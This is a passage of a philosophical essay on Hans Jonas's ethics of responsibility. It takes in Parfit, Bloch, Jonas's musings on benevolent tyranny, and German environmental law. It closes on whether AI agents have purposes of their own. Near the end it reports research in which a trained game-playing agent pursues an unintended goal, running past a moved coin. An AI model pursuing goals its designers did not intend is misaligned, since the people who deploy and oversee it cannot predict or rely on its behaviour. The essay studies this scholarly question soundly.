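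In a 1985 collection, *Technik, Medizin und Ethik*, Jonas also complained that biologists had gained the power to alter human beings just when the theory of evolution had taken away any valid idea of what a human being should be. He called this a "metaphysical neutralization" of man, which leaves people free to do whatever they want but without a guide to what they should want. Doctors had traditionally tried to restore a natural state, but a designer of human beings has no such state to aim at. This objection is strong against plans for a new humanity but weak against modest changes, because parents don't need a theory of human nature to know that preventing their child from going blind would be an improvement.

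Hottois thinks Jonas's whole appeal to purposes in nature serves to forbid human beings to alter themselves. On his reading, Jonas believed human evolution was complete, so individuals may still develop but the species may not. Neither biology nor the six steps support the idea that evolution is complete. The steps protect responsible beings, not a particular set of genes. Sève accepts that doctors may prevent serious hereditary diseases, but finds that Jonas's ethics offers no special help in deciding where to draw the line. For changes that leave freedom intact, Jonas has to rely on his rule about bad forecasts, which is most persuasive when the change is irreversible and affects everyone.

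### Parfit's non-identity problem

The English translation of Jonas's book appeared in 1984, the same year the British philosopher Derek Parfit published *Reasons and Persons*, which contains a puzzle about harming future people. Suppose a country can either conserve its resources or use them up. If it uses them up, people live slightly better for some time, and their distant descendants live much worse, though still well enough to be glad to be alive. The choice also affects who meets and marries whom and when they conceive. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different person. After a century or two, nobody alive under one policy would have been born under the other.

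The descendants who inherit the depleted country cannot say that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. The policy seems to have harmed nobody, yet almost everyone thinks something was wrong with it.

A duty owed to a person becomes puzzling when the act in question decides whether that person will exist. Tiarsmith observes that Jonas avoids this difficulty. Jonas wrote that the first imperative makes us responsible to "the Idea of Man" and not to future individuals. A generation that leaves a world in which nobody can live responsibly has failed in this duty, whoever is born there and even if nobody is born.

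Jonas's first imperative avoids Parfit's puzzle only in the gravest cases. Parfit's descendants are poorer, but they are as free and responsible as their ancestors, so using up the resources does not violate the imperative. To condemn the policy, Jonas would need to appeal to what the descendants could hold against us, and Parfit's puzzle applies to that kind of complaint. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This principle also refers to no particular persons, and it condemns the depletion without any theory of purposes in nature. It does not cover extinction, where the numbers differ. Since Jonas's imperative covers extinction but not ordinary decline, a person worried about both would need something like each of them.

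### From is to ought

Jonas offered the newborn as a counterexample to Hume's rule, and he also attacked the rule directly. He argued that it was an empty truth, because anyone who defines facts as free of value has already ruled out deriving value from them. He called the rule one of two modern dogmas, the other being that there are no metaphysical truths.

The reply is fair, but it moves the problem to an earlier step in the argument. Once we grant that the capacity for purposes is good in itself, it is not hard to derive a duty to preserve it. It is harder to get from the fact that a creature's life matters to the creature to the claim that others should care about it too. A tapeworm's survival may matter to the tapeworm, but its host can admit this and still take the medicine without guilt.

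Vittorio Hösle raised a different objection, which Tiarsmith adopts. Existence makes good and evil actions equally possible, so we cannot use it to tell them apart. Murder requires the capacity for purposes just as medicine does, and Tiarsmith concludes that this capacity may be valuable only as a means to acting rightly. Jonas could answer that he was only trying to show at this point that the capacity should survive, not to sort good purposes from bad ones. Many people do value freedom even though others misuse it. This answers Hösle on whether humanity should exist, but Jonas would have to rely on ordinary morality for most guidance about how people should treat one another.

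Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, the founders of discourse ethics, wanted to do without metaphysics. They looked for the basis of morality in what people must accept when they argue seriously. Apel held that anyone who argues appeals to an unlimited community of people who could examine his reasons. Someone who argues that it is permissible for humanity to die out would therefore undermine the community he appeals to. Apel also thought that preserving humanity was too modest an aim, and that people must keep working for a more just society as well.

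Apel's argument has the advantage of starting from something every critic is doing. However, a person may need others to examine his reasons now without needing people to exist for ever. Jurors, for example, must listen to one another until they reach a verdict, but the jury need not continue after that. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* adds that Apel treats future people as if they were partners in a conversation, while Jonas takes seriously that they cannot speak or answer.

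For Habermas, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free discussion, and philosophers in a society of many faiths can no longer expect agreement on a metaphysics of nature. This is a good reason not to base laws on Jonas's theory of the organism. Habermas's test is hard to apply to extinction, though, because a generation without successors leaves nobody to object. He came close to this problem in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), where he asked why people should want to go on living in a moral community at all. He answered that life in a moral vacuum would not be worth living, and admitted that this was not a moral judgement in his sense. Here his position is closer to Jonas's than his general rejection of metaphysics would suggest.

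Tiarsmith tries to keep the imperative but base it on fewer assumptions. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson had argued in 1967 that whether future people exist is a matter of preference, not morality. Tiarsmith replies that nobody can consider an ethical principle binding and be indifferent to whether it continues to exist, so every binding principle includes a duty to preserve its own preconditions. But someone who believes that cruelty is wrong need only want there to be no cruelty, and an empty planet contains none. The duty follows only if he also believes that the existence of moral beings is good. Sève suggests more modestly that it may be better to keep the imperatives of responsibility and give up the search for an ultimate foundation, since an unconvincing proof can weaken a duty that most people would accept without proof.

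### What Jonas thought he had proved

Jonas presented the superiority of purpose over purposelessness as an axiom, offered to the reader's intuition, and described the decision for purpose as an ultimate metaphysical choice "which can give no further account of itself". He also wrote that the command for humanity to exist is groundless, in the sense that nothing required the creation of human beings, but that once they existed, even through blind chance, they were bound by it. Sève finds this hard to reconcile with Jonas's attempt to derive the command from purposes in nature. Jonas later conceded that he could only offer thoughtful people an option supported by good reasons, and he hoped that a future metaphysics might do better.

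Jonas wanted the ban on gambling to hold without exception, yet by his own admission he rested it on a premise that was persuasive but unproven. His reasoning about uncertainty helps somewhat. If nobody knows for certain whether humanity ought to exist, a generation that ends it makes an irreversible decision on a doubtful question, while one that continues it leaves the question to people who may understand it better. Even someone who doubts the axiom can accept this reason for caution. It would not satisfy Benatar, who could point out that every generation that postpones the decision also brings more people into the world to suffer.

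## Utopia, politics and Jonas's account of his own path, 1979–1993

Jonas asked people to preserve humanity as it is, including its freedom to do wrong. Many of his first readers hoped for more. He devoted the last chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility* to the most ambitious version of their hope, the German Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch's *The Principle of Hope* (1954–59). The German title of Jonas's book, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, echoes Bloch's *Das Prinzip Hoffnung*.

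### The reply to Ernst Bloch

Bloch thought that daydreams, fairy tales, religions and revolutions all anticipate a world that does not exist yet, in which people would be at home. His formula was "S is not yet P", meaning that things have not yet become what they have the potential to be. He applied this above all to human beings, whose real history would begin only when they had abolished exploitation and want.

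Jonas first asked whether nature could support the plenty for everyone that a society without want requires. Bloch trusted technology to provide it, and wrote that a few hundred pounds of uranium and thorium would be enough to make the Sahara disappear and turn Greenland into a Riviera. Jonas examined the supplies of food, raw materials and energy. He warned that burning fossil fuels would warm the atmosphere, and that even a clean, unlimited source such as nuclear fusion would not remove the final limit, because the energy people use ends up as heat.

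A rough calculation illustrates this limit. In 1979 people used energy at a rate of about 10 trillion watts. Growing by 3 per cent a year, that rate would be a hundred times higher after about 156 years. Spread over the earth's surface, the heat would come to about 2 watts per square metre, close to the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far.

The calculation assumes that growth continues and that the energy comes from fuels. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the earth anyway. Farmers also feed almost twice as many people today as in 1979. Jonas conceded that all such predictions were uncertain and that a philosopher could only listen to the scientists about where nature's limits lie. His objection therefore shows that consumption cannot grow for ever, but not how much comfort the earth can provide for how many people. Jonas could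 still appeal to his rule about bad forecasts, since utopia would be an improvement rather than a rescue.

He also doubted that people would enjoy utopia. Karl Marx had written that the realm of freedom begins where work done from necessity ends, and Bloch expected people to turn their hobbies into vocations. Jonas thought that a life of hobbies would lose its seriousness. Someone who fishes for pleasure while machines feed the town is doing something that nobody needs. His warning about idleness is fair, but he underestimated how much necessary work would remain. Children in a classless society would still need to be brought up, and Jonas regarded parental care as the model of responsibility.

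Jonas objected most deeply to the idea that people so far have been only a preliminary to the true human beings. He held that genuine human beings have existed all along. Otherwise, every generation up to now would have lived for the sake of another. Jonas told Greisch and Gillen that people may improve their living conditions and perhaps their habits towards their neighbours, but that human beings as such do not need improving. He asked whether there could be a better Michelangelo, Beethoven or Francis of Assisi. He said that the superman Nietzsche awaited had already appeared whenever there had been a great human being.

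A follower of Bloch could reply that Bloch was thinking of the people who might have composed but spent their lives in a mine or died as infants, not hoping for a better Beethoven. Jonas could accept this, because he wanted everyone to develop the possibilities they have. They would then disagree about whether the end of want would change what human beings are or only let more of them become what some have already been. Nobody has the evidence to settle that, but Jonas needs only the weaker claim that a better future does not entitle anyone to treat the living as raw material.

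He thought the Marxist utopia did invite people to do this, because an absolute goal seems to justify any means. He supposed that even Stalin had some great aim. When Greisch offered a gentler example, the village in Akira Kurosawa's film *Dreams* whose people choose to live simply, Jonas called it an innocent dream but added that the earth has room for only a limited number of such villages, so anyone determined to bring about that life would have to get rid of the people left over. The only utopia he would defend was the survival of a humanity worthy of the name, and its utopian part was the hope that people would give up their habits of exploitation. He also accepted a fair distribution of rights across the world as a goal, provided that those in power gave up their privileges.

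This makes Jonas less opposed to hope than his reply to Bloch suggests. Coronel Tarancón (2023), in *La sabiduría del temor* ("The Wisdom of Fear"), argues that the real disagreement is about what hope and fear can teach. Hope extends our present picture of ourselves into the future, whereas fear shows us something about ourselves that we did not know. That is true of some hopes, such as the wish for a larger car, but less true of an enslaved people's hope for freedom, which can show them what they lack as clearly as any fear could.

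Wiese, in *The Life and Thought of Hans Jonas*, connects Jonas's reply to Bloch with religion. Jonas kept Judaism's doctrine that the created world is good but gave up its longing for a messiah who will redeem it. Wiese asks whether Jonas's concern for future people led him to neglect people suffering now, and whether he could have found room for some of Bloch's hope. The questions are fair, since someone who is hungry today has reason to want more than the preservation of what exists.

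### Restraint under capitalism and communism

If people must limit consumption, technology and population growth, some government has to bring this about. In 1979 Jonas compared capitalism and communism purely as means to that end. A profit-driven economy has to keep stimulating demand, while planners can in principle decide how much is enough. A government that does not face elections can also impose measures that voters would reject. According to Dinneen, Jonas credited Marxism with a "spirit of frugality" foreign to capitalist society and with the power to make people enthusiastic about sacrifice.

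He also saw reasons to doubt the communists, who had adopted Francis Bacon's programme of mastering nature and believed in technical progress at least as firmly as their rivals did. Dinneen points out that Jonas examined actual communist states as well as the theory. Jonas provisionally concluded that Marxism without its utopia might be the better instrument if an emergency made tyranny necessary, and he imagined a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights".

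Jonas went further in a few pages that have embarrassed his admirers. He wondered whether leaders would have to deceive the public for its own good, like the rulers in Plato's *Republic* who tell their citizens a "noble lie". They might have to put the principle of fear into practice "under the mask of the principle of hope", so that people would save the earth while believing that they were building paradise. They might also have to make an unequal society look equal. Political science might need a new Machiavelli to teach these things in secret. He then conceded that this might underestimate people, and that perhaps the grim truth could also inspire "not just the few but eventually the many as well".

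The American historian Richard Wolin drew attention to these pages in *Heidegger's Children* (2001) and charged Jonas with looking to a benevolent tyranny because he did not trust democracy. Kerry Whiteside objected that Jonas had compared real democracies with an idealised communism. Whiteside also thought the authoritarian politics followed from the ethics, because if only scientists can see the danger and the public will not restrain itself, the few who understand must rule everyone else. Marianna Gensabella Furnari found the noble lie self-contradictory, since it coerces people into a responsibility they ought to take on freely.

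Furnari's objection bears on Jonas's own principle, because the first imperative protects people's capacity for responsibility, and a government that lies to its citizens about what they are doing takes away their chance to use it. Jonas could answer that a dictatorship may end but extinction is permanent, so it is worse to have no further generations than to have one without political freedom. This answer justifies an emergency government only if it is temporary and averts the disaster, and nobody can check either condition if the rulers operate in secret.

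Dinneen defends Jonas by reading the passages on tyranny as a use of the heuristics of fear, a warning that critics have mistaken for a proposal. On this reading, Jonas pictures a dictatorship for the same reason that he recommends *Brave New World*, to make people recoil and change their habits while they are still free to choose. Dinneen cites Jonas's statement that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary".

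The reading suits the tone of the book, but not what Jonas said later. In Esprit's *Responsabilidad y perplejidad* (1994) ("Responsibility and Perplexity"), an interview from his last months that the French journal printed after his death, he denied having revealed the advantages of communism and said he had only weighed them. He also said he had thought the command economy better placed in some respects to deal with the environment, because it could hold down consumption. This was a sincere prediction, and he admitted that it had turned out wrong. Wolin is therefore right that Jonas seriously considered authoritarian rule, but Jonas could have thought a dictatorship more effective in an emergency without wanting one.

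The collapse of the communist states surprised Jonas. He told Greisch and Gillen in 1991 that he was not ashamed of this, since everyone had been surprised. The discovery that pollution was much worse in the East than in the West shook his argument more. He told Esprit that he still did not really understand why the East was worse.

Part of the answer is that Jonas had asked only whether a government could impose restraint, not whether it would want to or would know when. Communist planners rewarded factories for output, and the state was supposed to prevent the pollution it caused. In 1982 the East German government made environmental data secret. By the end of the decade, East German power stations and factories were emitting about five million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, several times as much as West Germany, which had almost four times as many people.

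Meanwhile, West Germany was a good test of Jonas's doubts about voters. Around 1981 scientists and journalists alarmed the public by warning that acid rain was killing the forests. In 1983 the government ordered large power stations to clean their exhaust gases, and by the end of the decade sulphur dioxide emissions had fallen by about two-thirds. Most of the forests survived, though researchers still disagree about how much this was due to the filters and how much the first forecasts had exaggerated. Jonas would have been content either way, because he had written that it may be the merit of prophets of doom "to have been wrong". But the case supports his trust in fear better than his distrust of democracy, because the government passed a law in response to the alarm that citizens expressed.

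Acid rain was an easy case in some ways. The dying trees were nearby, and the remedy added a little to electricity bills without changing how anyone lived. Jonas was thinking of harder cases. He told Esprit that voters care more about their jobs and incomes over the next few years than about the future of the planet. He warned that the West's victory over a worse system did not prove that its own could deal with a crisis it had done much to cause. His example was population growth. He thought couples had to stop at two children, but admitted to Greisch and Gillen that he had no acceptable way of bringing this about in a democracy. Since then birth rates have fallen below two children per woman in most of the world, largely without compulsion, as women gained schooling, work and contraception. China, which did use force, limited most urban couples to one child from about 1980 and is now trying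 to persuade its citizens to have more.

Coronel Tarancón calls the remaining problem the eco-authoritarian dilemma, in which people will not tolerate the measures needed to protect nature. He finds a way out in Jonas's own idea of fear. Once people accept a scientifically sound picture of the catastrophe, they can consent to the restrictions that would prevent it as the lesser evil. Britain's food rationing in the Second World War worked in roughly this way. But the British could see the enemy's aircraft and expected the war to end, whereas people cannot see a slow change in the climate in the same way or expect it to end.

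The interviewers from *Esprit* put a similar argument to Jonas. They said the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 had shown that nations can protect nature only if they reach an understanding, so democratic agreement was perhaps a condition of saving the earth and not an obstacle to it. Jonas called this an excellent argument, but he doubted that rich and poor countries would ever agree freely. He saw neither how such agreement could come about nor any alternative to it, and he thought an honest philosopher may admit to being perplexed. When they asked what hope his principle contained, he replied that it did not need to contain any. It contained a duty not to give in to fatalism, because whoever gives in helps bring about the fate he fears.

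### Sales, politicians and the law

Jonas estimated that his German publisher had sold about 30,000 copies of the book before he received the Peace Prize in 1987, and about 150,000 by 1991. He attributed most of the increase to the prize. He had not expected a difficult book full of technical terms to do so well. He thought it succeeded because people were already worried about the environment, and no philosopher had yet told them that their situation was new in human history and required a new kind of ethics.

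Politicians' interest in Jonas began before he won the prize. In the summer of 1980 a television interviewer asked the chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, which books he was taking on holiday, and he named Jonas's book as one of two. Egon Bahr, an architect of West Germany's reconciliation with the communist states, asked to meet Jonas in New York, and Jonas had to ask the consulate who Bahr was. The foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, told Jonas that he had often cited him in speeches. Jonas also heard of a parliamentary debate in which Christian Democrats and Social Democrats each quoted him and accused the other side of misreading him, though he could no longer remember the subject. The story shows that he was well known, and that accepting his principle did little to settle disagreements between the parties.

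German law contained the precautionary principle before Jonas's book appeared, so he cannot have been the source of the legal rule, though he may deserve the credit that scholars give him for the theory behind it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1959 required operators of nuclear plants to keep their precautions against damage up to date with science and technology. The Federal Immission Control Act of 1974, which covers air pollution, required factories to take precautions as well as protect against known dangers. In August 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court, ruling on the fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, held that the state must ensure the best possible precaution but that citizens have to accept the remaining remote risks.

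The Kalkar judges also differed from Jonas in accepting some residual risk in exchange for the use of technology, whereas he allowed none where humanity itself was at stake. Later versions of the precautionary principle were also less strict than his position. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage, and deciding which measures qualify requires weighing their costs. Jonas gave precaution a philosophical defence and a wide readership, and he may have helped it to spread, but lawyers had already developed it in a milder form and continued to do so.

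The case that he influenced the German constitution is somewhat stronger. In his 1987 prize speech he said that responsible democracies should write the protection of nature into their constitutions alongside human rights and peace, so that humanity's basic interests would not depend on short-term decisions. This also addressed his doubts about voters more democratically than a tyranny would, since citizens can bind themselves in advance when they are thinking of the long term. In 1994, the year after his death, parliament added Article 20a, under which the state protects the natural foundations of life "in responsibility for future generations".

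The wording sounds like Jonas, but it can't be credited to him without evidence from the drafting itself. A commission of experts had recommended such an article to the government in 1983, and the parties argued about it for the next ten years. By then the phrase was also in general use, especially after the United Nations report *Our Common Future* (1987) had defined sustainable development by the needs of future generations. Jonas was among the best-known advocates of an idea that others had already put forward.

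Greisch and Gillen told Jonas of a proposal to protect nature for its own sake, and of the French philosopher Michel Serres's idea of a contract with nature. Jonas considered the contract incoherent, because a holder of rights must be able to make claims and recognise those of others, and nature can do neither. He preferred to say that we owe something to the reality that produced us.

Article 20a has since had some of the effect Jonas hoped for. In March 2021 the Constitutional Court struck down part of a climate law because it left too much of the burden to the years after 2030. The judges held that, where the science is uncertain, the article obliges lawmakers to take account of reliable indications that serious or irreversible harm is possible. This is close to Jonas's rule about bad forecasts, although parliament still does the weighing.

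### One line of thought or several

Interviewers often asked Jonas what connected his work on Gnosticism with his critique of technology. In 1985 the Romanian historian of religions Ioan Culianu published a conversation with him titled "From Gnosticism to the Dangers of Technology", which suggests a single route. Jonas was less certain. When Greisch asked him about a common thread in 1991, he said that he had no objection to the connections others had proposed, but was not aware of them himself. A few minutes later he mentioned the Gnostics' radical dualism, which he had since tried to overcome, and said that this might be part of an answer.

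He answered differently when *Esprit* asked him. He said the only connection was that he had given up Gnosticism to turn to the permanent problem of philosophy, the place of human beings in reality. Yet in the same reply he compared the hostile world of the Gnostics with the indifferent world of modern science, and said he had been trying to overcome the dualism between nature and the human mind. In the two interviews he gave the same account of what he did, but not of whether it was a continuation. If he left Gnosticism because he found its central idea unacceptable, he both broke with it and took something from it.

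Bruneault (2010), in *Fondement d'une éthique pour la civilisation technologique*, takes up the 1991 remark and treats the criticism of dualism as the guiding principle of all Jonas's work. He distinguishes three forms of dualism and assigns one to each period of that work. The Gnostics separated God and the soul from the world, Descartes separated the mind from the body, and modern moral philosophers separate what ought to be from what is. He argues that Jonas rejected all three for related reasons.

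Marie-Geneviève Pinsart had proposed freedom as the common thread instead. Bruneault replies that freedom came into Jonas's work late and fits the Gnostic studies badly. But Bruneault overlooks some evidence in Pinsart's favour, since Jonas published a book about Augustine and the problem of freedom in 1930. Freedom is also central to his account of metabolism and to the human life he wanted to preserve. Dualism and freedom both run through his work from beginning to end, which suggests that a common thread is too easy to find, since most philosophers who write about mind, nature and morality touch on both themes somewhere.

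Jonas used the results of his work on biology as premises in his ethics, where the argument for the duty to future generations begins with the purposes of living things. His biology does not rest on his Gnostic studies in the same way, since nothing in his account of metabolism depends on what anyone believed in the second century. The Gnostic studies gave him the problem of nihilism, which he hoped to solve with his philosophy of life.

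Wiese concedes that Jonas was partly justified in stressing the breaks in his work, but sees a "deep inner coherence" in it. In his account, Jonas revolted all his life against attempts to escape from the world, driven by exile, war and the murder of his mother. Wiese also traces the revolt to the Jewish doctrine that the world is God's creation and therefore good. He suggests that Jonas played down this religious element in the 1979 book so as not to limit its appeal.

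Ernst Simon, a friend in Jerusalem, wrote to Jonas that phrases such as "divine image" did not fit a book that was supposed to do without religion. Jonas replied that he was a believer, which might explain his fondness for such phrases but could not justify it. Philosophy had to start from disbelief, and the biblical images could serve only as "symbolic shorthand" for insights that remained valid without them. In an unpublished lecture he argued that the ethics could do without God. Even a divine creator would have made the world because he thought it ought to exist, so the world's value cannot come from his having made it.

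The argument is sound, but it shows only that a believer too must explain why existence is good. Jonas's own explanation was the axiom that purpose is better than purposelessness. This intuition may well have come more easily to someone who had grown up with the first chapter of Genesis. That would explain why he found the axiom obvious, but it would not make the axiom false.

In 1984 Jonas set out his religious thoughts in a lecture at Tübingen, "The Concept of God after Auschwitz", on receiving a prize named after Leopold Lucas. Lucas was a rabbi who died in the Theresienstadt ghetto, and his wife Dorothea, like Jonas's mother, was murdered at Auschwitz. Wiese shows that Jonas had already sketched the lecture's ideas at Harvard in 1961 and published a version of the text in 1968. These dates do not support Vittorio Hösle's view that Jonas added this theology to his ethics afterwards.

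In the lecture Jonas tells a myth he invented. At the beginning God gave up his power so that the world could exist, and entrusted himself to chance and evolution. God suffers with the world and changes with it, and since human beings appeared his fate has depended on what they do. Jonas then argues that after Auschwitz nobody can hold that God is at once perfectly good, all-powerful and at least partly intelligible to us. In his view, a God who was not good, or whom we could not understand at all, would be foreign to Judaism. He therefore gives up omnipotence and concludes that God did not prevent the murders because he could not.

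Critics may doubt whether a God without power is still the God of the Bible, who led Israel out of Egypt. Jonas told *Esprit* that he had only wanted his myth to reconcile the experience of Auschwitz with the existence of a God he would have liked to keep, and that he did not intend to persuade anyone.

The lecture is the best evidence that Jonas's Gnostic studies still influenced him. He had spent his youth interpreting myths and now wrote one, in which God does not govern the world and human actions help to decide God's fate. The followers of Valentinus had also taught that human beings can help to restore God, but by leaving the world. For Jonas, God has no refuge outside the world and can succeed only if life in it goes well. His God also stakes everything on an uncertain outcome, which the 1979 book forbids human beings to do. Jonas could say that God at least staked what was his own,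 although the creatures who suffer from the result never agreed to it.

This connection runs through Jonas's theology and doesn't affect his ethics. He doesn't mention the Gnostics in any of the six steps by which he defended the duty to future generations, or in his ban on gambling with humanity's existence. A reader who knows nothing about Gnosticism can therefore judge the ethics on its merits. Without the Gnostic studies, Jonas would lose a historical parallel to modern nihilism and perhaps his reason for thinking that ethics needs a foundation in nature. The ethics depends more on his philosophy of the organism, which is the only support for the first of the six steps. Without that philosophy, the case for caution would still persuade anyone who already believes that humanity should continue.

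## Whether AI systems have purposes of their own

Jonas denied that the torpedo has purposes of its own because it has no metabolism, and he thought that only a being that must act in order to exist can have needs. In 1953 biologists had no general theory of how a living thing maintains itself. Since then two groups of researchers have proposed one. Both agree with Jonas that feedback alone is not purpose, but they disagree about whether science can explain purpose without appealing, as he did, to our own experience of being alive.

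### Living things as self-producing systems

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that a living thing is a system that produces itself. They called this autopoiesis, from the Greek words for "self" and "making". Their model was the single cell. The reactions inside a cell make the molecules of its membrane, and the reactions would stop if the membrane did not hold them together. A system is autopoietic if it is a network of processes whose products continually regenerate the network and separate it from its surroundings. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than itself.

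At first the two men described living systems as self-producing machines without purposes. Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, published the year after his death, Weber and Varela (2002) argued that self-production is itself purposive, and credited Jonas with having reached a similar concept of the organism by the early 1950s.

Weber and Varela started from Immanuel Kant, who thought that people cannot understand an organism purely as a mechanism and have to judge it as if it had purposes. Most later biologists kept the "as if" and treated purposes as a convenient way of talking about the results of natural selection. Weber and Varela wanted to drop the "as if". They argued that an autopoietic system has to go on making itself or cease to exist, so its continuation is its own goal rather than one an observer attributes to it. This goal gives things around the organism a meaning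 for it. Sucrose, for example, becomes food only when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to stay alive.

Weber and Varela thought that Jonas had lacked only a scientific theory of how matter organises itself. He had to describe life as a caprice of matter, whereas they could point to known processes in which chemical parts form a whole that then governs the parts. But their theory did not remove the main difficulty in his account of metabolism. They granted that a biochemist can describe the circle of reactions and membrane entirely from outside, and claimed that the circle also creates a point of view. They supported this claim with Jonas's own argument that we know from our own lives what striving is and recognise it in other creatures, but gave no reason to accept that argument that he had not already given in 1966.

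Weber and Varela conceded that an animal such as a fox, though made of autopoietic cells, does not as a whole produce itself in the same way, and they traced its identity to the configuration of its nervous system. If a configuration of nerve cells can give a creature a point of view, it is harder to say why a configuration of something else could not. They could reply that nerve cells are alive, but they would then have to explain what being alive contributes.

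### Conditions for an artificial agent

Ezequiel Di Paolo, who argued that an organism must also adapt if anything is to be at stake for it, had earlier studied adaptation in robots. Around 2000 he used simulated evolution to develop robots that steered towards a light. Their artificial neurons changed their connections only when their activity left a set range. When he swapped the robots' left and right sensors, they turned away from the light at first, but some later found it again, although he had never selected them for this ability. The robots adapted, but nothing was at stake for them, because a robot did not fall apart if its neurons stayed outside their range.

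The philosopher Evan Thompson gave the idea its most general form in *Mind in Life* (2007), arguing that life and mind share the same basic organisation, so that something of mind exists wherever there is life. Even if this is true and every bacterium has a rudimentary mind, things that are not alive might have minds too.

A claim about machines needs the opposite inference, from the absence of a lifelike organisation to the absence of purposes. Froese and Ziemke (2009) made this inference in *Enactive artificial intelligence* by setting two conditions for artificial agents. The system must generate and maintain its own identity, and it must regulate its interactions with its surroundings in light of limits beyond which it would cease to exist. They were criticising engineers who believed that a robot would have a mind of its own if it had a body and sensors instead of an abstract model of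 the world, even though the engineers still decided what counted as success. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low meets neither condition. Nothing it does maintains its circuits, the manufacturer chose the battery level at which it turns back, and a flat battery does not destroy it.

### Parts that maintain one another

Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and Maël Montévil developed the organisational account, which describes the same circularity more exactly. Its basic concept is the constraint, something that limits how a process can unfold. Enzymes constrain chemical reactions, and blood vessels constrain the movement of blood.

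In an organism the constraints depend on one another. The heart drives blood through the vessels, and the vessels carry oxygen to the heart muscle, which would fail within minutes without it. Moreno and his colleagues use the term "closure of constraints" for systems in which each constraint helps to maintain others and needs others to maintain it. Such a system is closed only in this sense, since matter and energy have to keep flowing through it to repair parts that wear out.

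Sachs finds both sides of Jonas's needful freedom here. The organism is free because its closed organisation cushions it against many changes in its surroundings, and needy because it constantly requires matter and energy.

The theory also distinguishes a candle flame from a cell. The flame helps to sustain itself but does not make the wick or find another candle. A cell builds its own membrane, takes in sources of energy and expels its waste, so it maintains some of the conditions on which its existence depends. Sachs admits that it is not entirely clear why further constraints should make the difference between a system that merely organises itself and one that determines itself.

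Closure, unlike feedback, gives a system a standard of success that does not come from a builder. Someone can say that a torpedo has missed only if they know what it is for. A heart that beats too weakly fails by a standard that comes from the organism, because the heart depends on the circulation it is supposed to maintain.

Sachs therefore concludes that Jonas was right that the feedback of the 1940s cannot account for an organism's purposes, because its signal circulates through a fixed structure that it does not help create. In an organism, the causation is circular because the parts continually maintain one another. Scientists can study this process, so in Sachs's view Jonas was wrong to think that no circular causation could explain purpose and that our belief in purpose had to rest on our experience of being alive. Sachs advises cognitive scientists to build on the organisational account,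 and leaves open whether philosophers of nature still need Jonas.

The argument is convincing about goals but less so about concern. A biologist can accept every step and still ask whether anything matters to a bacterium. Sachs concedes that the theory may identify the kind of causation that purpose depends on without explaining how purpose arises from processes that have none. Another difficulty is that a company seems to satisfy closure, since its staff, contracts and equipment maintain one another while money and materials flow through it. Yet few people think anything is at stake for the company beyond what is at stake for the people in it.

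### Language models without metabolism

A language model calculates likely continuations of a text using its weights, a very large set of numbers that engineers adjust during training. Many AI agents, systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human input, are built around a language model. By the organisational standard, these agents have no purposes of their own. The weights are stored in a file, and running the model neither wears it out nor renews it. Someone can store the file for ten years and then run the model again unchanged. Technicians replace the chips that fail, and the model's activity does nothing to repair them.

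The biologist Johannes Jaeger reached this conclusion in "Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry" (2024). He argued that organisms manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, whereas an algorithm receives its goal from someone else. He added that organisms face a "large world", in which most problems are not well defined, while an algorithm works in a small world of well-defined problems. This second claim, about abilities, looks weaker than it did when he wrote, because people now give AI agents vague jobs such as finding out why a website has become slow. Jaeger could still say that people defined the task on which engineers trained the model, but that would be a claim about where its goals came from rather than what it can handle.

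The neuroscientist Anil Seth connects life with consciousness more than with goals. In "Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism" (2025), he argues that brains regulate the bodies that keep them alive, and that consciousness may depend on this regulation. If so, a computer simulation of a brain might not be conscious, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet. Seth presents this view as plausible, not proven. Even if he is right, a system without experience might have goals.

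Functionalists reject the appeal to life. They define a mental state by its role: what causes it, what behaviour it produces and how it relates to other states. Whatever plays the role of a desire is a desire, whether it is in a brain or a chip. In "AI Wellbeing" (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini apply this approach to programs that record a language model's observations and plans as text and consult them before acting. In a simulated village from 2023, one such character began with the aim of giving a Valentine's Day party and invited the others. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such systems have beliefs and desires on the leading theories, and that some may already have wellbeing if getting what one desires makes one's life go better. In "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2024), Patrick Butlin defends the more modest claim that systems which learn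 from rewards meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency.

The functionalists have better examples than the cyberneticians had. A torpedo can do little but approach its target, whereas an AI agent may well respond to the news that a war has ended, and to many other changes. There is also some evidence that AI systems choose consistently. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in "Utility Engineering" (2025), asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that the choices of larger models came closer to a single consistent ranking. But a ranking inferred from answers to a questionnaire need not guide what a system does when carrying out a task.

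Jaeger holds that a goal has to arise from a system's need to keep itself in existence, while a functionalist requires only that the goal play the right part in producing behaviour. They could therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it has a goal of its own.

### A goal that nobody gave

Jonas could locate a machine's purpose in the people who build and use it, or deny that there was one. Trained AI systems make this choice awkward. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program they had trained to play a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character often ran past it to the end. The program still steered the character past obstacles, so it had not simply broken down. The researchers can call this a failure because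 they wanted the character to reach the coin, but their purpose does not predict where the character will go next.

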